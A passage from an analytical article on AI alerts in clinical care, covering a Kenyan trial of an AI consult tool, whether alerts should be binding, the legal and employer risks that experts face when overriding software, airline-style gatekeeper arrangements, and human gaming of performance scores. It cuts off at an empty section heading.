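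A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the notes. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result leaned towards the tool instead, with an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

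Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the likeliest cause is that patients were unevenly spread. The trial randomized clinicians, who saw different numbers of patients at different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures whatever the software, the raw totals partly measure where the patients went. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result:

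| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. Differences between individual clinicians can have the same effect.

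The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit. Its interval runs from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not independent results, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but little chance of detecting anything smaller. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

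### Should red alerts be binding?

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

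| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the advice fully** | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| **Followed it partly** | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| **Did not follow it** | 232 | 18 | 214 |

These figures seem to support binding alerts. Clinicians did not fully follow 738 pieces of advice that the panel considered sound. A binding rule would have enforced all of them, but also 33 unsafe ones that clinicians wholly or partly resisted. By the break-even arithmetic, the rule would be worthwhile unless the average unsafe alert did more than 22 times as much harm as the average sound one did good.

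Clinicians were also poor at telling unsafe alerts from sound ones, so their review of the advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. They fully followed 9 of the 42 unsafe alerts (21%) and 180 of the 918 sound ones (20%). They rejected unsafe advice outright more often (40% against 22%), but 42 alerts are too few to measure this difference precisely. In the review of the earlier, button-operated version, physicians judged that 115 of 1,469 responses contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians had adopted that advice fully or partly in 67 cases, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

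The argument for binding alerts has a gap, however, because advice can be sound without being better than what the clinician had already decided. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour with the physicians' ratings of the same visits:

| Part of the visit | Errors when left red | Errors when left green |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | 68% | 34% |
| **Diagnosis** | 46% | 21% |
| **History** | 33% | 15% |
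| **Tests ordered** | 29% | 31% |

Red alerts identified worse treatment decisions, but the raters found no meaningful error in about a third of the treatments that stayed red, or in more than half of the diagnoses that did. For tests, the colour was almost uninformative. A clinic that made every red alert binding would therefore force changes to many decisions that physicians found acceptable. Binding alerts might still make sense for treatment, where red was most informative, but the trial's effect on patients was uncertain, so there is little reason to expect a large average gain.

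Binding alerts would also prevent good deviations that the clinician had already explained. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. With a binding alert, the patient might have had to take tablets. The model may give such a reason too little weight even when the clinician has recorded it.

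The model and the clinicians in the trial limit what other institutions can conclude from it. The trial used GPT-4o, and a newer model might give unsafe advice less often. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and a slower model that reasons for longer could give its advice too late to be useful. The clinicians were not specialists. A consultant cardiologist probably has more good reasons to depart from a general model's advice than a clinical officer who sees every kind of patient, so the 28.4% does not apply to a cardiology ward.

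### The judges were applying a norm too

The panel also reached its verdicts by comparing a record with a view of correct practice. It judged full compliance justified in 180 cases, exactly the number of fully followed alerts whose advice it had rated safe and appropriate. This suggests that it judged clinicians largely by how it had rated the advice. If so, the 28.4% is close to a measure of conformity to the panel's opinion. If a clinician skipped a recommended test because the patient could not pay, and did not record that reason, the panel would probably have judged the deviation unjustified.

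Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit in the 2025 study also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 out of 1, in the same range as that of the airline pilots who reviewed flights. When Korom and colleagues had two newer OpenAI models do the rating, the estimated reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to about 20%. The models may have rated visits more consistently than the physicians did, or they may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had shaped.

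In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether the person judging a care plan has seen the patient. At two clinics in Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. For some patients, academic physicians also compared the plans, using only the notes.

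The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory results supported their view. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. The revised plans did not detect significantly more disease. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were barely better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

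The study tested a different tool in a different country, so it does not overturn the Kenyan results. The physicians on site also had their own habits and could have been wrong where they disagreed with the academics. But the study shows that a language model can make notes look better to a reader without clearly improving the care they describe, which would also fit the Kenyan trial. A buyer who wants to know whether overrides are justified should therefore have some of them judged by an expert who examined the case independently.

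### Why people ignored older alerts

Hospitals have used simpler alerts for decades, mostly to warn doctors that a drug they are ordering might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Experts ignored many of these alerts for good reasons. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate.

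At Penda, by contrast, the panel thought that only 18 of 232 outright refusals, about 8%, were justified. A model that reads the whole note may raise fewer pointless alerts than a rule that checks only two drug names. The difference could also come from the clinicians' training or from stricter judges, and nobody has tested both kinds of alert on the same cases.

The bigger danger of pointless alerts is alert fatigue, in which people stop reading the useful ones too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. Prescribers overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7% of them. The alerts they most often overrode wrongly included drug-allergy alerts, which can prevent a fatal reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug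 tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alarms create and that carries over to true alarms.

Doctors may also override an alert because they want to postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of these alerts, most commonly because they wanted to repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient first. A system that counts those responses as refusals makes careful doctors look disobedient. A "remind me later" button would let them defer the alert instead of overriding it.

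### Choosing the form of the alert

An interrupting alert is justified when the possible harm is serious and the alert is usually right. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found randomized trials only for alerts that interrupt, so the evidence for silent ones is weaker. Doctors opened only about 5% of the Dutch software's silent notices. During the 2025 Kenyan study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the model had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see, because it was running in shadow mode. Silent notices suit lesser problems because they leave the expert's attention free for serious ones. Penda started with only red pop-ups and added its yellow bell for this purpose.

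An alert before the expert acts can prevent harm, and Penda's experience suggests that it should come before the expert has told the client what will happen. But at that point the software has only an incomplete record, and the alert takes up time. A review afterwards, as in flight monitoring, uses the full record and delays nobody, but it can help only later patients. It suits decisions that an expert has to make in seconds and patterns that appear only over many cases.

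**Advisory or blocking.** An advisory alert, or soft stop, lets the expert continue, sometimes after acknowledging it, while a hard stop does not. Advisory alerts are useful because the expert may know something missing from the record, and a mistaken alert then delays them by only a few seconds. But people also ignore sound advice, as most of the clinicians in Kenya did at least in part, which is the argument for blocking.

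Blocking can work when the rule is narrow and waiting is safe. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports on a hard stop for a test that detects this gut bacterium. The test cannot distinguish an infection from harmless carriage, and the bacterium causes only 10% to 20% of diarrhoea in hospital patients. The block reduced unnecessary tests, and the hospital reported no harm from delayed ones. Recorded infections also fell, probably in part because fewer tests find fewer carriers. But the near-block on combining warfarin with an antibiotic delayed drugs that four patients needed immediately.

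Designers can also choose something between a dismissible alert and an absolute block. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that some hard stops let the user continue after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. This protects justified deviation if someone qualified answers quickly, which a small clinic may not be able to arrange at night. A lighter version asks the expert for a short reason and lets the decision go ahead, though the recorded reason can matter if the patient later sues. For a system like AI Consult, the evidence supports interrupting with red alerts and reviewing refusals afterwards. It would justify blocking only for alerts that have proved reliable, such as those for a dangerous dose for a child's weight, and only if the clinician can quickly override the block in an emergency.

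## Protecting an expert who overrides the system

An override button is useful only if experts are willing to press it. If a clinician dismisses an alert and the patient gets worse, the record will show that the clinician went ahead despite a warning. Following a mistaken alert leaves no such record, so experts can have good personal reasons to follow a flag they believe is wrong. The evidence on this concerns advice rather than enforcement, and most of it comes from bail courts and from experiments in which people judged hypothetical malpractice cases.

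### What it costs to ignore a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe the problem with a mathematical model. In their main example, a judge can detain a defendant, which is the safe choice, or release them, which is the risky one. Detaining somebody who would have behaved well causes a loss *a*. Releasing somebody who then misses a hearing or commits an offence causes a loss *b*. If the judge puts the chance of misconduct at *p*, releasing the defendant is better when

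*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A recommendation from software gives the judge information, which may change *p*. McLaughlin and Spiess add a second effect. If the software recommended detention and the judge releases somebody who then offends, the judge also suffers a personal loss *d*, such as an audit or public criticism. The judge will now release only when

*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *d* is 5. The highest risk at which the judge releases somebody then falls from 20% to 10%. A judge who has already taken the recommendation into account, and still puts the risk at 15%, will detain the defendant. Society's expected loss is 0.6 from release and 0.85 from detention, but the judge's own expected loss from release is 1.35. Likewise, a judge who faces a penalty for detaining somebody whom the software would have released may release a defendant when detention would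 be better for society.

The personal loss an expert faces for a wrong override matters most in hard cases. An expert who is certain of the outcome can ignore that loss, but one who is unsure may decide mainly by what the software recommended. The institution then loses whatever the expert knew that the software did not.

McLaughlin and Spiess give a simple example that shows how much is at stake. The judge and the software each hold one clue, a number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The software recommends detention when its number is above one half. With the same made-up values for *a* and *b*, the average loss per case works out as follows:

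| What the judge faces | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.40 |
| A recommendation, with no personal cost for overriding it | 0.20 |
| A personal cost of 5 for a bad release against advice | 0.21 |
| A personal cost of 15 for any error against advice | 0.44 |

Mild pressure in one direction reduces the software's value only slightly here, but heavy pressure in both directions makes a recommendation worse than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings no way of choosing recommendations does better than giving the expert none.

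In their model, the expert is penalized only for overrides that turn out badly. Some workplaces make every override harder. In some Chinese courts, for example, judges reportedly have to justify a departure to the court's leaders before they can proceed. Judges face this requirement even when they are sure and right, so it probably discourages more good deviations than the model implies.

The researchers propose changing the advice. If experts are too reluctant to overrule one recommendation, the software should give it less often. It could also answer "don't know" in borderline cases or withhold its risk score, leaving experts to use their own information. But the calculation assumes that experts know how the software chooses its advice and respond sensibly. A hospital that had chosen to have its software warn less often would also struggle to explain that to the family of a patient who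 died. The alternative is to reduce *d*, which depends on employers, courts and legislators.

### What happened when Kentucky added recommendations

This effect is hard to measure in practice because a new system usually introduces predictions and recommendations together. In Kentucky, though, judges already had a risk score for each defendant when the state began recommending, in June 2011, that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and according to the Minneapolis Fed, high risk began at 14. The recommendation therefore covered a defendant with 13 points but not one with 14, although the two were almost equally risky.

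Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions before and after the change, using high-risk defendants as a control group. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% for those just below the cut-off.

The new policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring, and that requirement may have caused part of this rise. Albright estimated how often judges were already using the scores by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. They appeared to have used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

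A second check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score added no new information. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases somebody on the state's advice and it goes wrong, the designers of the advice share the blame. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, since judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state considered proper, or used it to save time. For someone designing a system, the reason matters less than the size of the effect, because in each case the wording of the advice changed decisions that the underlying prediction had not changed.

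The recommendation in Kentucky favoured release, but other studies that Albright cites suggest that such advice can move decisions in either direction. Hausman found that American immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, though its predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that recommended sentences that were too high or too low because of calculation errors still affected the sentences judges gave. This is close to following a wrong flag, although many of the judges may not have noticed the error.

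### How jurors see an expert who disagreed with the AI

For doctors, much of the personal cost is the fear of a lawsuit. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether that fear is reasonable with two groups of 652 and 682 American adults, who acted as jurors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Everyone read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed only in what an AI system had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate. This is the share who sided with the plaintiff:

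| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI involved** | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| **AI missed it too** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong** | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| **AI flagged it** | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| **AI flagged it, and half its flags are false alarms** | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but jurors sided with the plaintiff nearly 1.5 times as often when the AI had flagged it as when the AI had missed it too. This gap is an estimate of the model's *d*. Like *d*, it applies only to overrides that went wrong, because a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm rarely ends up in court.

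Telling jurors about false alarms removed the whole penalty for overriding the system in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case it lowered the figure by less than six points, which could be due to chance with only about 136 people in each group. The defence also depends on the system's false-alarm rate. If the rate is low, disclosing it would help the radiologist little and might hurt. A hospital that wants its experts to be able to use this defence has to measure the rate on its own patients and share it with those experts.

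Changing the order of the work had a larger effect than the lung-cancer disclosure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified*, a follow-up study of the brain-bleed case, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overrode a correct flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan once and 53% against the one who read it twice, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine.

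Reading first without the AI also lets the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the flag, so it probably helps patients as well as defendants. The drawback is that it takes more time. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, asks whether radiologists could find time for a second look, and reports Bernstein's concern that some will instead order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

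Reading a short summary alone is different from sitting on a real jury, which hears witnesses and argues about the case. Specialists might also be more forgiving. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with 248 German physicians, because German courts appoint and rely on their own medical experts. They also surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public. All of them read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose, and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

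When the AI recommended the standard dose, German physicians rated a doctor who accepted it 6.0 and one who rejected it 5.3. The gap was about as wide among Americans and slightly narrower among ordinary Germans, so the lower rating for overriding does not seem to come only from laypeople's faith in computers. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly, though the physician sample was small enough that a real difference could have been missed.

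A system that scores experts against a guideline nearly always recommends the standard treatment, so a doctor who overrides it departs from both the guideline and the software. These ratings suggest that this is the hardest position to defend. The study had no version without an AI, so it cannot separate the effects of the two departures.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists surveyed said they worried about their legal position when overriding the tool. About as many said frequent false alarms made them doubt their own decisions.

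### Pressure from the employer

Nurses describe the threat of discipline, which is more immediate than that of a lawsuit. Bannon's Wall Street Journal article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) reports the case of a cancer nurse in California whose patient triggered an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. Hospital rules allowed an override with a doctor's approval, but the nurse expected to be disciplined if the decision proved mistaken, and drew blood as the protocol required.

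The same article reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against the patient's interests. Of those, 17% could override it freely, 31% could not override it, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against much of this software, so its members may not be typical. The survey also gives only the nurses' view of whether the algorithm was wrong.

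Hospitals object that a right to override could protect bad care. Sepsis can kill within hours, and a nurse who dismisses a correct alert out of habit should not be able to end the inquiry by citing professional judgement. The concern is reasonable, because overrides in several fields do more harm than good on average. But it does not justify punishing someone for the override itself, since a hospital can discipline a nurse for missing sepsis whether or not a computer raised an alert.

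The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), as amended in June, would have written that distinction into law. It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on an output. Workers would still have had to meet the normal standard of care, and they could have complained of retaliation to the state's Labor Commissioner. Another clause would have stopped a developer or hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the system.

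The word "solely" made the protection narrow, because an employer who wanted to punish an override could usually find a second reason, such as a late note or a colleague's complaint. The word also resolves much of the hospitals' objection, since they could still have disciplined a nurse for poor care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, in a message that did not discuss the liability clause. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), his stated reason was that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. Somebody has to judge whether an override was sound, but a labour office is poorly placed to do it, and the hospital that bought the software has an interest in the answer. A panel of clinicians from outside the hospital could have advised the commissioner.

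On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing tasks reserved to licensed staff. The duty falls on the facility, and Nonalgorithmic notes that protection for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not become law. A nurse in the same position as the one with the leukaemia patient could argue that the discipline rule breaches the facility's duty, but would have to persuade someone to enforce that duty.

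Newsom also signed SB 947, which protects employees in general. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and a human must corroborate any decision that rests primarily on such a system (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The reviewer has to use other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, and the worker must receive written notice and the name of a person who can explain the decision (Bot Mutiny, *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings*, 2026). The law applies from July 1, 2027 (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026).

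Having a reviewer corroborate the software's score helps an expert whom the software has scored wrongly. It helps less when the expert did deviate, because the reviewer can confirm the deviation without asking whether it was right. The check is also weaker if the manager's evaluation already reflects earlier scores from the same software.

### Utah's draft and the rules in Europe

Utah is working on a broader law. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft language on November 24, 2026 for the 2027 legislative session, and describes it as open to change. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would bar hospitals from requiring anyone to use an AI tool as a condition of employment. It would also require them to state in writing who may act on a tool's output and when a clinician must review or overrule it.

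The draft also sets out what counts as meaningful review by a clinician. Checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, or letting the output take effect unless somebody stops it would not qualify. Neither would a review by a clinician who had too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand. This deals with a common problem with override rights, where a clinician who gets forty alerts an hour has the authority to refuse them but no time to work out which to refuse.

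The liability clause may unintentionally discourage clinicians from overriding the software. Using or not using AI would not by itself breach the standard of care. But a clinician who acts on an output that turns out to be wrong would be presumed to have met the standard, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Nonalgorithmic describes no matching presumption for a clinician who overrides an output and turns out to be wrong. Lowering the legal risk of following the software has the same effect on choices as raising the legal risk of overriding it. Kentucky's judges responded strongly to what may have been a similar change. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Such laws carry the same risk if they cover only clinicians who did as the product advised. Legislators could avoid it by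 giving equal protection to a clinician who overrides for a reason that a competent colleague would accept.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and employers must tell workers before using it. The Act scheduled these duties for August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest, so an employer should check which date applies. A separate ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, took effect in February 2025.

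The right to override belongs to the overseer, who may not be the expert. A radiologist who uses an AI tool oversees it, but in a call centre the overseer is probably a supervisor, and the worker is being scored. The right then helps the worker only if the supervisor is willing to overrule the score.

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects staff who oversee algorithms, but only at companies that assign work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must give these staff the authority to override automated decisions and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Using an alert system does not by itself bring a hospital under these rules, but legislators who want to protect clinicians could borrow the wording.

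### How airlines separate monitoring from punishment

Airlines have the longest experience with this problem. Their aircraft record nearly everything a crew does, and the airline knows who was flying, but the recordings don't show why the crew acted as it did. One of the most atypical take-offs in the easyJet test probably came from a good response to a sudden change in the wind, and a pilot who expected punishment might have refused to discuss it. Airlines and regulators therefore promise not to punish crews for what routine monitoring finds, in exchange for explanations.

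Since 2001, section 13.401 of the US federal aviation regulations has committed the FAA not to use data from an airline's approved flight-data programme in enforcement actions against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must correct the problems it finds and give the FAA summary statistics. European rules require airlines with larger aircraft to run such a programme, which must be non-punitive and protect the source of the data.

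An agreement between the airline and its pilots, usually made through their union, covers what the airline itself may do to a pilot, which these rules do not settle. European guidance recommends a written procedure, signed by both sides, that sets out who may see the data, how long the airline keeps it, when a pilot gets extra training and when confidentiality ends.

The central figure in these agreements is the gatekeeper, the one person allowed to link a monitored record to a named professional. FAA guidance says that the gatekeeper is normally a member of the pilots' association, not a manager. A typical case runs as follows:

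1. Software scans the recordings and flags an event, such as a fast approach. The analysts see the measurements without the crew's names, and without details such as the flight number and date that would let them look the names up.
2. If the measurements do not explain the event, the gatekeeper identifies the crew and speaks to them in private.
3. The gatekeeper passes the explanation back without the names. The crew may have had a late instruction from a controller, or may simply have misjudged the descent.
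4. A team that includes pilots reviews the events together. Many fast approaches to one runway suggest a problem with the route or the procedure, which the airline can fix for everyone.
5. A pilot who needs practice can get advice or training through the gatekeeper, and no disciplinary record follows.
6. After an agreed period the airline deletes the link to the crew, and only the de-identified trend remains.

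The exceptions are the hardest part to write. The American rule excludes criminal and deliberate acts from protection. European guidance lets the parties agree to withdraw confidentiality for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern, so a pilot who keeps flying dangerously after several conversations can be identified. If an airline took the word "deliberate" literally, the exception could remove much of the promised protection, because observers saw crews deliberately depart from procedure on 49% of the flights in the line audits. However, a recorder doesn't capture intent, and a crew is unlikely to disclose it if a phone call can lead to punishment.

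The evidence for this arrangement comes more from long practice than from controlled comparison. Airlines with few unstable approaches typically talked to their pilots after each one, but they also set stricter limits, so nobody knows how much the conversations contributed. The promise also does not guarantee that an airline will use the data well, since it can collect de-identified trends for years and change nothing.

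### Would a gatekeeper work in a hospital?

A hospital could divide the work in much the same way by sending every override to a clinician whom the staff trust and who does not manage them. This clinician would ask for the reason and pass only that and the facts of the case to the committee that maintains the alerts. In the case of the leukaemia patient, the clinician could have cleared the sepsis alert in a minute and reported that the software misreads such patients. The nurse's supervisor would have learned about the fault in the alert but not who had refused it.

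Anonymity is much harder to achieve in a hospital than in an airline. An airline's analysts do not need to know who flew, but a hospital has to keep the clinician's name in the patient's chart because colleagues use the chart to continue the treatment, and many managers can open it. Even a report without names can identify someone when the numbers are small. If one cardiologist covers each night and a monthly report lists three overrides on the night of the 14th, anyone with the rota knows who made them. The hospital can withhold counts for small groups, but it mostly has to rely on a promise not to open charts to find out who overrode an alert. It would log who opens each chart so that staff can check that the promise is kept.

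Patients harmed after an override also have claims that passengers on an uneventful flight do not, since they are entitled to an explanation and may sue. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives legal protection to analyses that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organization, but a court can still see the chart. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore find the flag, and the mock juries show how jurors might respond. Even if a gatekeeper removes clinicians' fear of their employer, they may still fear being sued.

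The exception for deliberate acts would need new wording. Every conscious override is deliberate, so a hospital policy that copied the exception would fail to protect the decisions it was written for. A workable version would deny protection for intentional harm, falsified records and work under the influence of drugs or alcohol. For repeated poor decisions, it could follow the European guidance and let the gatekeeper bring in a panel of specialists after an agreed number of conversations. Having the panel judge the care would avoid Newsom's objection to leaving such questions to a labour office.

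Withholding names from managers has a drawback. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after managers began coaching them and ranking them against colleagues, and a hospital with a strict gatekeeper would give up the ranking. As a compromise, the gatekeeper or the software could send each clinician their own figures while managers see only the totals. This keeps most of the feedback but removes the pressure from managers, which can be worthwhile if many of the alerts are wrong.

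### Would it work in a call centre?

Removing names is harder in a call centre than in an airline. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente and, because of a hoarse voice, has struggled with software that scores empathy. An airline monitors flights mainly to find hazards, which it can do without names, but a call centre often buys such software to find out how each worker performs. The voice on the recording also identifies the worker.

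The balance of power also differs. Pilots are expensive to replace and have strong unions, and a regulator backs the promise not to punish them. Call-centre workers often have none of these protections. Their employer could sign the same agreement, but would have little reason to keep it once a manager wanted to dismiss someone.

Some parts of the arrangement could still help. An employer could use the empathy score only for coaching, not for decisions about pay or dismissal, and have a union or works council check that it does. Workers could appeal a score to someone who listens to the call without seeing the score. If that person often disagreed with the software about hoarse voices or accents, the employer would have found a fault that affects many workers, and could correct the scores of all of them, including those who never complained.

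## Checking whether experts game the score

Experts who are protected from punishment may still have reasons to want a good score, and they can often raise it without doing better work. For example, a doctor may score poorly because too few of their patients get the anticoagulant that a guideline recommends. The doctor can record a contraindication that the patient does not have, send complicated patients to a colleague, or spend the consultation on stroke risk and neglect everything else. The doctor can also prescribe the drug to someone likely to bleed, and if the patient does bleed, it will count against another department. A check that catches one of these may miss the others. The best evidence on such gaming comes from audits tied to publicity, pay or legal penalties, and only the most recent of it involves AI.

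### Changing the record

High school students in New York have to score at least 65 on five core Regents exams to earn a standard diploma, and for years 55 was enough for a lesser one. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school graded the exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010, teachers in New York City raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short of a cut-off, or about 6% of all core exams. Teachers did this in schools of every kind, but the share of near misses they raised ranged from 24% at some schools to 56% at others.

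The researchers concluded that many teachers simply wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. The city graded schools partly on exam results, but the researchers found that neither these ratings nor performance pay explained the pattern. Removing a bonus will therefore not always stop the gaming.

The teachers corrected errors in only one direction and stopped once the student had passed. Imprecise essay marking alone does not explain that pattern, even though a given 63 might well deserve a 65. Raising a student's score increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10, probably because some students moved on without having learned the basics.

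The exam itself was sound, but the grading was open to manipulation. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that had just failed, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

### Choosing easier cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. It later added figures for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things the adjustment leaves out. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the published figures led them to accept only healthier candidates.

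Early studies found that deaths among bypass patients fell, and credited the report cards. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that deaths would also fall if surgeons turned away the sickest patients, even if surgery did not improve. The study therefore also followed elderly heart attack patients. Nearly everyone who survives a heart attack goes to hospital, whatever surgeons prefer, so report cards should not change who is in that group. The study compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using each patient's hospital spending in the previous year as a measure of illness.

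Between 1990 and 1994, this measure fell by 7% for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and barely changed in other states. For heart-attack patients it rose by 8% to 9% in both groups, so the two states' populations had not become healthier. Surgeons did more bypasses, but the increase went entirely to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among patients who had been, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Spending rose too. When the researchers counted only bypass patients, as the early studies had, they found the same apparent improvement, with deaths within a year down by about one percentage point.

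Report cards also did some good. Sicker heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, as intended if those hospitals are better. The data cover at most four years, and over a longer period weak surgeons might stop operating while others improve. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has the illness instead of everyone who has the operation, so that surgeons cannot remove patients from the figures by declining to operate.

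### Moving effort to what the score measures

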